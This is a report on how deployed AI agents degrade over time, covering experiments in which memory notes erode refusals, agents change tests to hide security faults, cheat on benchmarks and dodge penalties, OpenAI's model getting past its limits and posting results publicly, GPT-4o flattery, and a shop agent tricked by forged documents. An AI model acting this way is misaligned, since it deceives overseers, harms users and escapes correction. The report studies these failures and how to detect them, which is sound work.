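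The association was probably accurate, but the agent went wrong by treating the rating as the goal. There were only ten test requests, so each one moves the score by ten percentage points. The experiment therefore shows how a collapse can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

A larger test used 40 hand-written cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave a model a history of past actions and feedback, then a new request. Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of responses repeated behaviour that had earned praise, at the expense of the user or the business. One medical agent, whose notes favoured reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Without the notes, no model gave an unsafe response. The researchers wrote the misleading histories themselves, so the test shows that models follow such notes but not how often agents write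 them.

In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent's loss of refusals came from its own experience. They had the agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, fix real software bugs for three rounds and draw strategies from its work, then asked it to write harmful code.

| Response to harmful coding requests | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced the harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% |
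| Neither | 0% | 25% |

Refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but successful harm rose by only 20, so counting refusals alone would more than double the apparent damage.

The same researchers tested self-training, in which a model sets itself coding puzzles and updates its weights by solving them. They trained two small Qwen models for 200 steps and checked every ten steps how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. This rate fell gradually, although the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful.

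### Notes from harmless tasks

The coding agent's prompt was longer after learning because it now included strategies. Long prompts can degrade a model's behaviour whatever they contain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*.

The researchers let agents running on seven models learn only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful requests. When the memory stayed fixed after learning, the agents carried out a larger share of the harmful requests in all 21 comparisons (seven models on three tests). In a second version, the agents kept adding notes as they worked. For the control, the researchers removed the notes and had GPT-4o expand the agent's standing instructions to the average length of the retrieved notes.

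| Harmful requests carried out | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o, household | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, web | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |

The longer instructions left behaviour mostly unchanged, so the content of the notes caused most of the increase. Claude's rise on the web test is only five requests out of 100 and could be chance on its own. Similar results across models are more convincing. The control is flawed because GPT-4o expanded instructions that already included safety requirements, and the extra text may have made the agents more careful. Irrelevant notes in the same format would have been a more neutral comparison.

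Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on the web test, 95% of these cases involved notes that gave steps for completing a task. Such notes contain no guidance on when to stop. In the household test, however, 39% of Claude's cases came from notes that mainly fixed the format of its output, which let it complete tasks it had previously failed. These notes made the agent more skilled, and other improvements to it might have had the same effect.

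Retrieving more notes at a time made agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. The rate of harmful actions rose sharply at the start, then levelled off without falling back. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B's rate went from about 52% to just over 55% in more than 800 steps. A fairly short test with the memory switched on would have caught much of this.

Real agents also receive harmful requests, and their notes record how they responded. Zhao and colleagues mixed experience from 50 harmful tasks into the agents' memories. Notes of carrying out these tasks made the agents even less safe. Notes of refusing them limited the harm, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse those too. Similarly, a shop's agent with many refused refunds in its memory might turn away a customer whose parcel had arrived broken.

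### Newer models and broader notes

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, five of them made by Anthropic, where one of the researchers works.

In one experiment, agents did low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note about this. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task, such as changing a payment, in which the agent should have checked first. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in under 1% of runs. With the notes, the rates across four sets of tasks were 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus.

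A user might tell an agent during a clean-up not to ask for confirmation. An agent that later follows a note of this instruction exactly does no harm if the note says that it applies only to clean-ups, but skips confirmation on every task if the note omits that condition. Liang and colleagues had a model rate 599 notes, and it rated 93% as broader than the user's instruction. Agents given raw transcripts of the same chores usually did less damage than agents given notes, but they still did some, so agents also apply instructions too broadly when they read them.

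In another experiment, the agents first repaired outdated software tests, which are small programs that check whether other programs work, and made notes. They were then given correct tests that had caught a real fault, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The agents could not edit the faulty program. With notes from ten repair sessions, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 hid 77–80% of the security faults by changing the tests, compared with at most 15% without notes. After just one repair session, both Sonnet models hid more than half of the faults in the full set of cases.

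On a benchmark where an agent can pass only by cheating, notes raised Sonnet 4.6's cheating rate by only four points and Opus 4.8's from 29% to 74%. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model, went from 18% to 19%. The effect therefore grew with ability among the Sonnet and Opus models but nearly vanished in Fable 5.

Liang and colleagues built the tasks to provoke these failures and loaded the notes automatically, whereas an agent with hundreds of notes might not retrieve the harmful one. Their results are strong evidence that a single careless note can cause such a failure, but only weak evidence of how often this happens.

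A note can also preserve a false belief. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), agents kept notes while running simulated stores for about 90 days. Grok 4.7 ran two versions of the same store. In one, shortages had no lasting effect, and in the other, customers who received too little ordered less afterwards. In both, it wrote that eight days of history contained no evidence of shortages reducing future orders. The belief did no harm in the first store, but in the second, orders from the affected customers fell to 11–20% of the volume without shortages. On day 89, the notes still listed customers' sensitivity to shortages as unverified.

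### Feedback that rewards risk

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models memories that already mixed sound notes with misleading ones, such as a story that coffee had relieved a migraine. Each model then handled three related requests in turn, and each response became a new note. In one version, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful answers.

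| Average unsafe responses, nine models | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral version | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| Biased user | 75% | 85% | 88% |

These averages come from the results for individual models. The paper's summary gives 71.6%, 84.9% and 87.8% for the biased version, a steeper rise than the individual results support.

Some of the rise is unrelated to memory. When the researchers ran a few models without memory, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on tasks that used software tools still rose from 78% to 89% over the three rounds. The later requests were probably harder. The gap between the two versions in the same round, which reached eight points in round three, is a better measure of the biased user's effect.

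Memory itself had a large effect on how safely the models answered questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67% of first-round questions with the contaminated notes and 27% without them. On the tool tasks, Qwen3-32B did about equally badly with or without the notes.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that an agent that learns from its own experience can pass a tipping point, after which its original training no longer governs what it does. In one experiment, models solving mathematics problems lost 0.7 points for using a coding tool or 0.2 for reasoning without it, and earned 1.2 points for a correct answer to an easy problem or 5 for a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.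 An agent that had just solved several easy problems without the tool might wrongly leave it out on a hard one.

The table shows how often models used the tool on hard problems as their record of easy problems grew. Han and colleagues had further trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool, one on examples of preferred and rejected answers and the other with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
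|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 53% | 38% | 33% | 27% | 25% |
| Trained on preferred answers | 59% | 59% | 45% | 37% | 38% | 29% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 57% | 41% | 33% | 27% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 48% | 45% | 46% | 50% | 47% |

Han and colleagues report the sharpest drop between rounds two and three, but in their figures every Qwen version fell fastest before that. The version trained by reinforcement learning also had smaller and smaller losses in most rounds. This looks more like a gradual decline than a tipping point. Not using a calculator-like tool is also a mild kind of misalignment.

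Their second experiment does contain a tipping point, because they built one into the rules. Eight agents each chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, it shrank by 20%. An agent that thinks collusion will succeed with probability *q* expects colluding to multiply its capital by 1.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), which is above one only when *q* exceeds a half. Early successes drew in more agents when the rules required two or four colluders, and early failures discouraged them when the rules required six or eight.

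The experiments with memory and training therefore differ in the shape of the decline.

| Experiment | What changed | Pattern | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training on coding puzzles | Weights | Steady decline over 200 steps | Two small models, smoothed curve |
| Customer service ratings | Notes | Stable for 50 rounds, then collapse | Ten test requests each time |
| Harmless web and household tasks | Notes | Early rise, then a plateau | Older models |
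| Easy mathematics problems | Record of past rounds | Fastest fall in the first two rounds | Small models, five rounds |
| Repairing out-of-date tests | Notes | Large change after one session in some models | Tasks built to provoke failure |

Notes may change behaviour more abruptly than training because one sentence can apply to every later task, while each training step changes the weights only a little. But the curves are not fully comparable, because the researchers smoothed the self-training curve, which hides sudden drops.

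Averaging over many agents can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose 100 copies of the shop's agent each have a 2% chance per round of paying the refund that starts the bad habit. About 18% will have changed after ten rounds and 64% after 50. The share rises smoothly, although each agent that changes does so in a single round. A manager who watches only the average would see behavior worsen slowly and might look for a cause that acts slowly.

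### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates the weights of its coding agent, Composer, while the agent is deployed. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process, which AI Beat covered in *the agent learns to dodge* (March 2026). Cursor collects users' interactions with Composer, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs its benchmarks and releases the new version. It can repeat this as often as every five hours. Cursor had earlier used the method to train another of its models, Tab.

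In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The same training also taught Composer two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor at first left broken tool commands out of the training data, so Composer learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written.

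Cursor says the second habit would have sharply reduced how often Composer edited code if monitoring had not caught it. Monitoring worked because Cursor was already measuring that rate. Jackson and colleagues say that users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so the reward would not reflect a security fault that surfaces months later. At five hours per version, the small losses per update calculated earlier could add up over 50 updates in under 11 days. Cursor has published no safety measurements across versions that would show whether this happens.

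OpenAI also used feedback from users to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. Learning through notes is easier to offer because a developer does not need to retrain anything. Anthropic provides the memory tool that the agents in Liang and colleagues' experiments used, and Lin and colleagues studied OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source agent systems that update themselves. The laboratory results do not establish how common such failures are in real use. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes the same point about research on memory risks more generally.

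### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to treat notes as references and decide independently. In Shao and colleagues' coding experiment, this raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost. Xie and colleagues' safety instructions cut unsafe answers to first-round questions from 76.2% to 55.5% but had almost no effect in the tool tasks.

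Letting the agent correct its notes worked better. With a correction tool and web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 19% of first-round questions instead of 67%. But the agent has to do extra work before it answers, and most models got worse at spotting misleading notes over the rounds.

Weights are harder to repair. Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, which raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75% but left it less safe than it had been before self-training.

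A company can instead test each update to an agent's memory before storing it. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), the best settings of such a method achieved gains of 9–12% with a harmful-update rate of 2.5–4.5%, and typically needed 20 to 40 checks per proposed update. An agent that proposes 100 updates a day would need 2,000 to 4,000 checks a day. If each stored update independently had a 2.5% chance of being harmful, the chance of storing at least one harmful update in the first 100 would still be 92%.

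The checks also have to cover more than the latest task. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) finds that agents lose skills they had already mastered as they adapt, whether the change is in their memory, skills, workflow or weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that evidence of greater ability is not evidence of safety. Testers also need to run the agent with its notes rather than only read them, because Liang and colleagues found that ratings of how broad a note was did not consistently predict whether an agent would act unsafely.

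To check whether the notes are causing a rise in refunds, the shop's manager could make two copies of the live agent each week, disconnect both from the payment system, and clear one copy's notes. If both copies then receive the same 200 requests and the one with notes consistently approves more refunds, the memory is probably the cause. The comparison takes 400 test conversations a week, and it would miss a problem that comes from customers, such as a rumour that mentioning a lawyer gets a refund.

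## Case reports from deployed AI systems

Companies rarely publish comparisons like the one between the manager's two copies, but they sometimes describe what went wrong after a release. Three such accounts, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, give enough detail to compare what the developer had tested with how the failure was discovered.

### A model that kept trying

In 2026, OpenAI's staff had to stop using a long-running model for a time. OpenAI had announced around May that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying, and it sometimes got past limits that OpenAI had set. OpenAI's evaluations missed this behavior, possibly because earlier models had usually given up and reported back to the user.

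In one case, OpenAI was using a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible as an internal evaluation. The model being evaluated found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions call for public submissions, and after about an hour of trying, the model submitted its result publicly. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other entrants had already seen the idea and used it, and six later record entries cite it. Although OpenAI had limited who could use the model, its actions still affected people outside the company.

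In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and told the user that it was bypassing a safeguard. This disclosure made the failure easy to recognise in the logs.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into tests and trained the model further. It also built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

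The replay is a weak test because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to the same failures, and OpenAI gives no counts. OpenAI also reported seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. If staff ran 100 long sessions in that time and the monitor missed nothing, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper confidence limit for serious failures at about 3% of sessions.

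OpenAI does not say when the model's internal use began or when the company paused access, so outsiders cannot tell how long the failures took to appear. The only duration it gives is the hour the model spent on the contest entry. A very short test could miss a failure that slow, but an evaluation lasting an afternoon could have caught it.

### An update that users preferred

OpenAI began sending an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about another day. The Decoder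 reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) that users had also complained publicly.

Before release, the GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI had discussed flattery as a risk in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its release tests measured flattery. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

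The A/B test measured user approval correctly, but people approve of flattery even though it is a fault. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, so both the training and the test favoured answers that users liked. A larger test with the same measures would probably have confirmed the same preference more precisely. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Testing each change separately could not have detected this combined effect.

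In its first public statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer A/B test might have revealed the problem, but OpenAI does not say how long its test ran. The public noticed within a few days, which suggests that changing what the test measured would have helped more than running it longer.

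The flattery was present from the first day of the GPT-4o update. Users may have noticed it so soon because the model changed almost overnight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and if each had added a fifth of the flattery, nobody would have seen a sudden difference. Any slower harm, such as users coming to depend on the model's praise, would have taken longer to develop than the few days the update was live.

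OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Another fault in ChatGPT takes longer to appear. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August after several cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI stated that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. Parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

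In its own description of this slow failure, OpenAI gives no failure rates and does not say how long a conversation has to be before the failure appears. It says only that it learned of the problem "over time". OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so the weakness may have existed for more than two years before the company described it.

OpenAI later said that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, The Decoder reports. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI dealt with warning signs that are spread over several conversations and may look harmless on their own. A separate model now writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT receives them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In the same update, OpenAI trained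 ChatGPT to recognise risk that builds up within one conversation. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could be a rise in safe responses from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The second would leave most responses unsafe. The notes could also be wrong, as agents' notes sometimes were in the laboratory. OpenAI's notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in its own checks.

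### A shopkeeper that gave its stock away

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the vending simulation, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that staff named Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to generate profits and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It kept notes because the model could not process the shop's full history at once.

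An earlier Claude model had done well in the simulation, but customers in the office could also argue with the agent, and they immediately did. During the experiment, which the journalist Noor Al-Sibai describes as month-long, the agent handed out discount codes, gave away items including a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end the discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

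Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, the weakness was there from the first day. A short test could have shown that the agent gives in to customers, but it would have taken a test of several days to see it correct itself and then slip back.

On 31 March, the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff, which never took place, where it was told that the episode was an April Fool's joke. After this it recovered. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered.

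Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the second phase of an AI-run shop, with newer models, better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, acting as chief executive. After the new executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price. The executive refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the more useful change was making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

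The shop had largely stopped making weekly losses by the end, but the records cannot show why. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and its employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. A manager who saw only that the agent was giving fewer discounts could not tell whether it had become harder to persuade or people had stopped trying.

Anthropic therefore found new customers, installing the shop in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal for three weeks in mid-November 2025. The columnist Joanna Stern ran the test and wrote an account, which To Vima republished. The first version, on the old Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a handful of journalists could write to it, but then nearly 70 joined. One reporter spent hours and sent more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a free-for-all. Another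 cited an invented company rule, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish to give away, and its losses passed $1,000.

After a week, Anthropic brought in the newer version, which had an executive agent. The new version refused price cuts for a while, until the first reporter presented forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the executive's powers. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

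Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent might have lost track of its goals because its context had filled up. But over the same days, more people were pressuring the agent, and they pushed harder and used better forgeries. Anthropic could have separated the two explanations by copying the agent before the reporter's first message, filling one copy's context with ordinary orders, and sending both copies the same forged documents.

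Andon Labs now runs shops and cafés with AI agents in charge. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), its co-founder Lukas Petersson doubts that humans could do much better than the agent in the office shop. He has a commercial interest in this claim, and the article gives no accounts to support it. When about 25 Fortune journalists tested a newer agent, it rejected a forged letter on hotel paper. It also lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before it was due. This test was much shorter and smaller than the one at the Wall Street Journal, so the rejected letter is weak evidence that the newer agent would withstand weeks of pressure.

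### A study of 695 public incidents

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for patterns in a much larger set of cases. They searched 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, for cases involving AI agents, which they defined broadly enough to include chatbots. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against its sources and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had caused harm through its dealings with people.

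The incidents were sorted into 12 kinds of failure, and a single incident could belong to several. The kind closest to goal drift is *accumulated behavioural drift*, in which an agent moves away from its intended role, or from what the user currently wants, over repeated interaction. It was identified in 56 incidents, or 8%. In 43 of these a person took part at every step, and in 13 the agent worked largely alone.

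Two of the researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for drift was 0.74, the lowest of the 12 kinds. If drift was as common in those 139 incidents as in the whole set, each researcher would have found about 11 cases. With a kappa of 0.74, they would have agreed on eight or nine and disagreed on about five. The total of 56 is therefore rough, even as a count of press reports.

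Wang and colleagues also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the same rate held across all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents, and the 695 in the study are roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two collections. All 23 missed incidents in the sample fit the kinds of failure the study had already identified.

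Some of the drift was much faster than the word suggests. Users turned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, abusive within 16 hours of its release in 2016. The study describes the Wall Street Journal shop as gradually moving away from its profit goal over three weeks, but in Stern's account, two versions of the agent each collapsed within days, after particular people had deceived them. The researchers recorded the context, the people affected and the consequences of each incident, but not how long the failure had taken to develop.

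Incident collections make it hard to determine how quickly a failure developed. The AI Incident Database's entry on the shop's failure, *Incident 1313*, relies on a single article and uses that article's date, 18 December 2025. The editors note that the losses began within days of the installation in mid-November and that the exact date is unknown. Measuring from installation to the database's date would therefore put the delay at about a month instead of days.

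Wang and colleagues warn that their counts reflect press coverage and cannot show how common each failure is. Press records favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and rarely include failures that a company caught internally or that nobody noticed. This bias probably affects slow failures most, because a reporter can more easily write about a shop that gave away a PlayStation than one whose refunds rose by 1% a week.

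Some slow failures reach the press once they end in disaster. One example is the death of a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot system regularly for months. On his last trip, Autopilot steered for 37 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The change was in his habits, but the incident record starts with the crash.

### Which failures a limited release would catch

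The table compares the cases by who noticed the failure and how quickly.

| Case | What earlier tests had shown | Who noticed | Time until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | No sign of the failures | Staff monitoring limited internal use | Not published |
| GPT-4o update | Good scores and satisfied users, but some uneasy testers | Users and OpenAI's staff | Two to three days after full release |
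| Safeguards in long conversations | Not published | OpenAI | Not published |
| Shop in Anthropic's office | Good average profits in a simulation | Customers and the staff running it | Within the first month |
| Shop in the newsroom | Better results, with known weaknesses | Journalists | Days |

The GPT-4o update had reached all of ChatGPT's users before OpenAI withdrew it, and its small A/B test had misleadingly favored the update. The clearest successes for a limited release are therefore the long-running model and the two shops. In all three, the failure appeared while people were still monitoring the system, and it left a record. Anyone who read that record could recognize the failure, such as a price of zero, without a control group.

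A limited release would probably miss failures that lack those features. If each of the shop's refunds looks reasonable, a supervisor who reads the log will approve them one by one. If people like the harmful behaviour, their ratings will hide it, as happened with GPT-4o. Habits like the driver's take months to form, so a company that widens access after three weeks will not see them in its first users.

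Small releases also produce few long conversations. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a conversation each week long enough to weaken the safeguards, and one in 100 of those conversations turns to a dangerous subject. A release to 100,000 people would produce about one such conversation a week, which reviewers could easily overlook, while a release to 100 million would produce about 1,000.

Published cases also cover only failures that someone noticed, so they cannot show how many a limited release missed. Better records would make these cases more useful. Wang and colleagues want incident collections to record how much the agent did after the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed and whether anyone could undo the outcome. For slow failures, the collections would also need to record the agent's age and the size of its memory when it first caused harm. The company running the system can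 usually find both in its logs, but a journalist seldom can.

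## Long-term holdouts, staged rollouts and surrogate measures

A supervisor can see that a price of zero is wrong without a comparison group, but could not tell from individual conversations that the shop's customers were leaving slightly faster than they would have without the agent. A long-term holdout can measure that kind of effect. Online platforms have used holdouts for more than a decade, mostly to learn how a change affects their business.

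### Building and reading a holdout

Suppose the shop has 200,000 customers. Before it switches on the refund agent, the manager picks 20,000 of them at random and keeps them on the old service, run by human staff. After a year she calculates

effect = average outcome with the agent − average outcome in the holdout.

If profit per customer was $46 with the agent and $48 in the holdout, the agent cost the shop $2 per customer. The holiday season affected both groups alike, so it can't explain the gap.

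Luck could still explain the gap if the groups are small. For the same error risks as in the comparison of the agent's updates, each of two equal groups needs about

n = 16 × variance ÷ effect².

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. If profit varies between customers with a standard deviation of $60, the variance is 3,600, and detecting a $2 effect takes 14,400 customers per group. When the other group is many times larger than the holdout, its average has almost no noise, so the holdout needs only about 7,200 customers.

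Because the formula squares the effect, an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| Outcome over a year | Old version | New version | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who leave | 10% | 11% | 15,000 |
| Customers who leave | 10% | 10.5% | 59,000 |
| Customers who leave | 10% | 10.1% | 1.4 million |
| Customers who suffer a rare, serious harm | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 240,000 |

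Only a very large company could keep 240,000 people on an old version to find out whether a rare harm had doubled.

People who drop out can distort the result. Suppose each group starts with 800 satisfied customers, who rate the shop 8 out of 10, and 200 dissatisfied ones, who rate it 3. Both groups average 7.0. The agent then annoys 150 of the dissatisfied customers so much that they leave. The remaining 850 average 7.7 when surveyed, so the agent appears to have made people happier. The manager can avoid this by counting everyone she originally assigned and choosing an outcome that also exists for people who leave, such as total spending.

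Holdouts also leak, because someone who opens a second account or clears the browser cookie that the company uses to recognise them may end up with the new version. If a quarter of the holdout has the new version, the measured effect shrinks to three-quarters of the true one, and the groups need to be 1.8 times as large to detect it as reliably. Leaks tend to grow over the months, so they do the most damage in the long experiments meant to catch slow failures.

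A company may also use one holdout to measure the cumulative effect of many changes. Facebook's testing platform does this by withholding all its experimental changes from a group of users, as Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Facebook has also withheld adverts from 0.5% of its users since 2013, so a company can maintain a holdout for years.

A holdout of this kind measures the combined effect of many changes. Suppose a company launches 25 changes in a year, each of which raised spending by 0.2% in its own two-week test. The gains should add up to about 5%, but the holdout shows 2%. Some of the gains may have faded, and some changes may have interfered with each other. The company also launched only the changes that tested well, and some of those did so by chance. The holdout can't show which of the 25 changes caused the shortfall.

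### Staged rollouts and random start dates

Companies more often release a product in steps. Suppose a company with a million users gives a new version to 1% of them in the first week, 10% in the second, 50% in the third and everyone in the fourth, and can stop at any step. This limits the damage from failures that appear within days. But by the time everyone has the new version, only 10,000 people have used it for three weeks. If about 10% of users normally leave in that time, the company can detect only changes of about 0.85 percentage points or more in a group that size. The longer a harm takes to develop, the fewer people have had time to show it before the release is complete.

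After a full release, nobody is left on the old version for comparison. The company can still see how many people leave each month, but not how many would have left anyway. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba randomly gave an AI assistant to some of 5,940 new customer service staff for four weeks, ending on 19 February 2024. The company gave it to all its customer service staff the next day. The experiment was too short to show whether relying on suggestions slowly weakened the staff's own skills.

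A staged rollout allows a fair comparison only if the order in which people start is random. Companies often begin with their own employees or with volunteers, who differ from later users in many ways. A *randomised staggered start*, also called a stepped-wedge design, assigns each group's start date at random. The table shows how many months four groups have used a product if they start two months apart.

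| Group | Month 0 | Month 2 | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 8 | Month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starts | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| B | Waiting | Starts | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| C | Waiting | Waiting | Starts | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| D | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Starts | 2 | 4 |

A harm that takes five months to develop appears in group A while group D is still waiting, so the company can stop before everyone is exposed. If the harm takes eight months, it appears in month 8, when everyone already has the product. The company can still detect it because group A now does worse than group D, but it is too late to protect the others. In month 14 group D develops the harm too, and the gap may close. A harm that appears within days of starting would leave no gap after month 6, because all the groups would have it.

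### Changes in people and changes in products

The gap between early and late starters combines changes in the product with changes in its users. Google's engineers met this problem when studying *ads blindness*, in which users who see too many poor adverts learn to ignore adverts in general. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to isolate what users have learned.

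One way to measure how users adapt to a change is to show two random groups different versions for several months, then show both groups the same version. Any remaining difference must come from the earlier months. This method gives no results until the experiment has ended, so Google added another group, drawn afresh every day from users who normally see the old version. On any given day, this group and the long-term group both see the new version, but only the long-term group has had months to get used to it. The difference between them measures users' learning while the experiment is still running.

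Google used these methods on ten changes to the number and ranking of its adverts. In each case, users' willingness to click drifted towards a new level along a curve close to

learned effect after time t = final effect × (1 − e^(−kt)),

with the same learning rate *k* for all ten. If users complete half the change in a month, they complete 87.5% of it in three, which was the usual length of a study. Google could then estimate the rest. Extrapolation like this works when one gradual process continues, but a failure that begins in month five leaves no trace in the first three months of the curve.

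The results led Google to roughly halve the number of adverts on its mobile search pages over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. They worked in Google's advertising group, where it would have been more convenient to find that more adverts paid off.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

A company that can't wait a year for a result may try to predict it from the first few weeks. Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several early measures into one prediction in *The Surrogate Index* (2025). Their method needs two sets of data. The experiment supplies the early measures for people with and without the new version. Older records, which need not come from an experiment, supply both the early measures and the late outcome.

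From the older records, the company estimates the average late outcome *Y* for people with early measures *s* and background characteristics *x*:

index(*s*, *x*) = average of *Y* among people with *S* = *s* and *X* = *x*.

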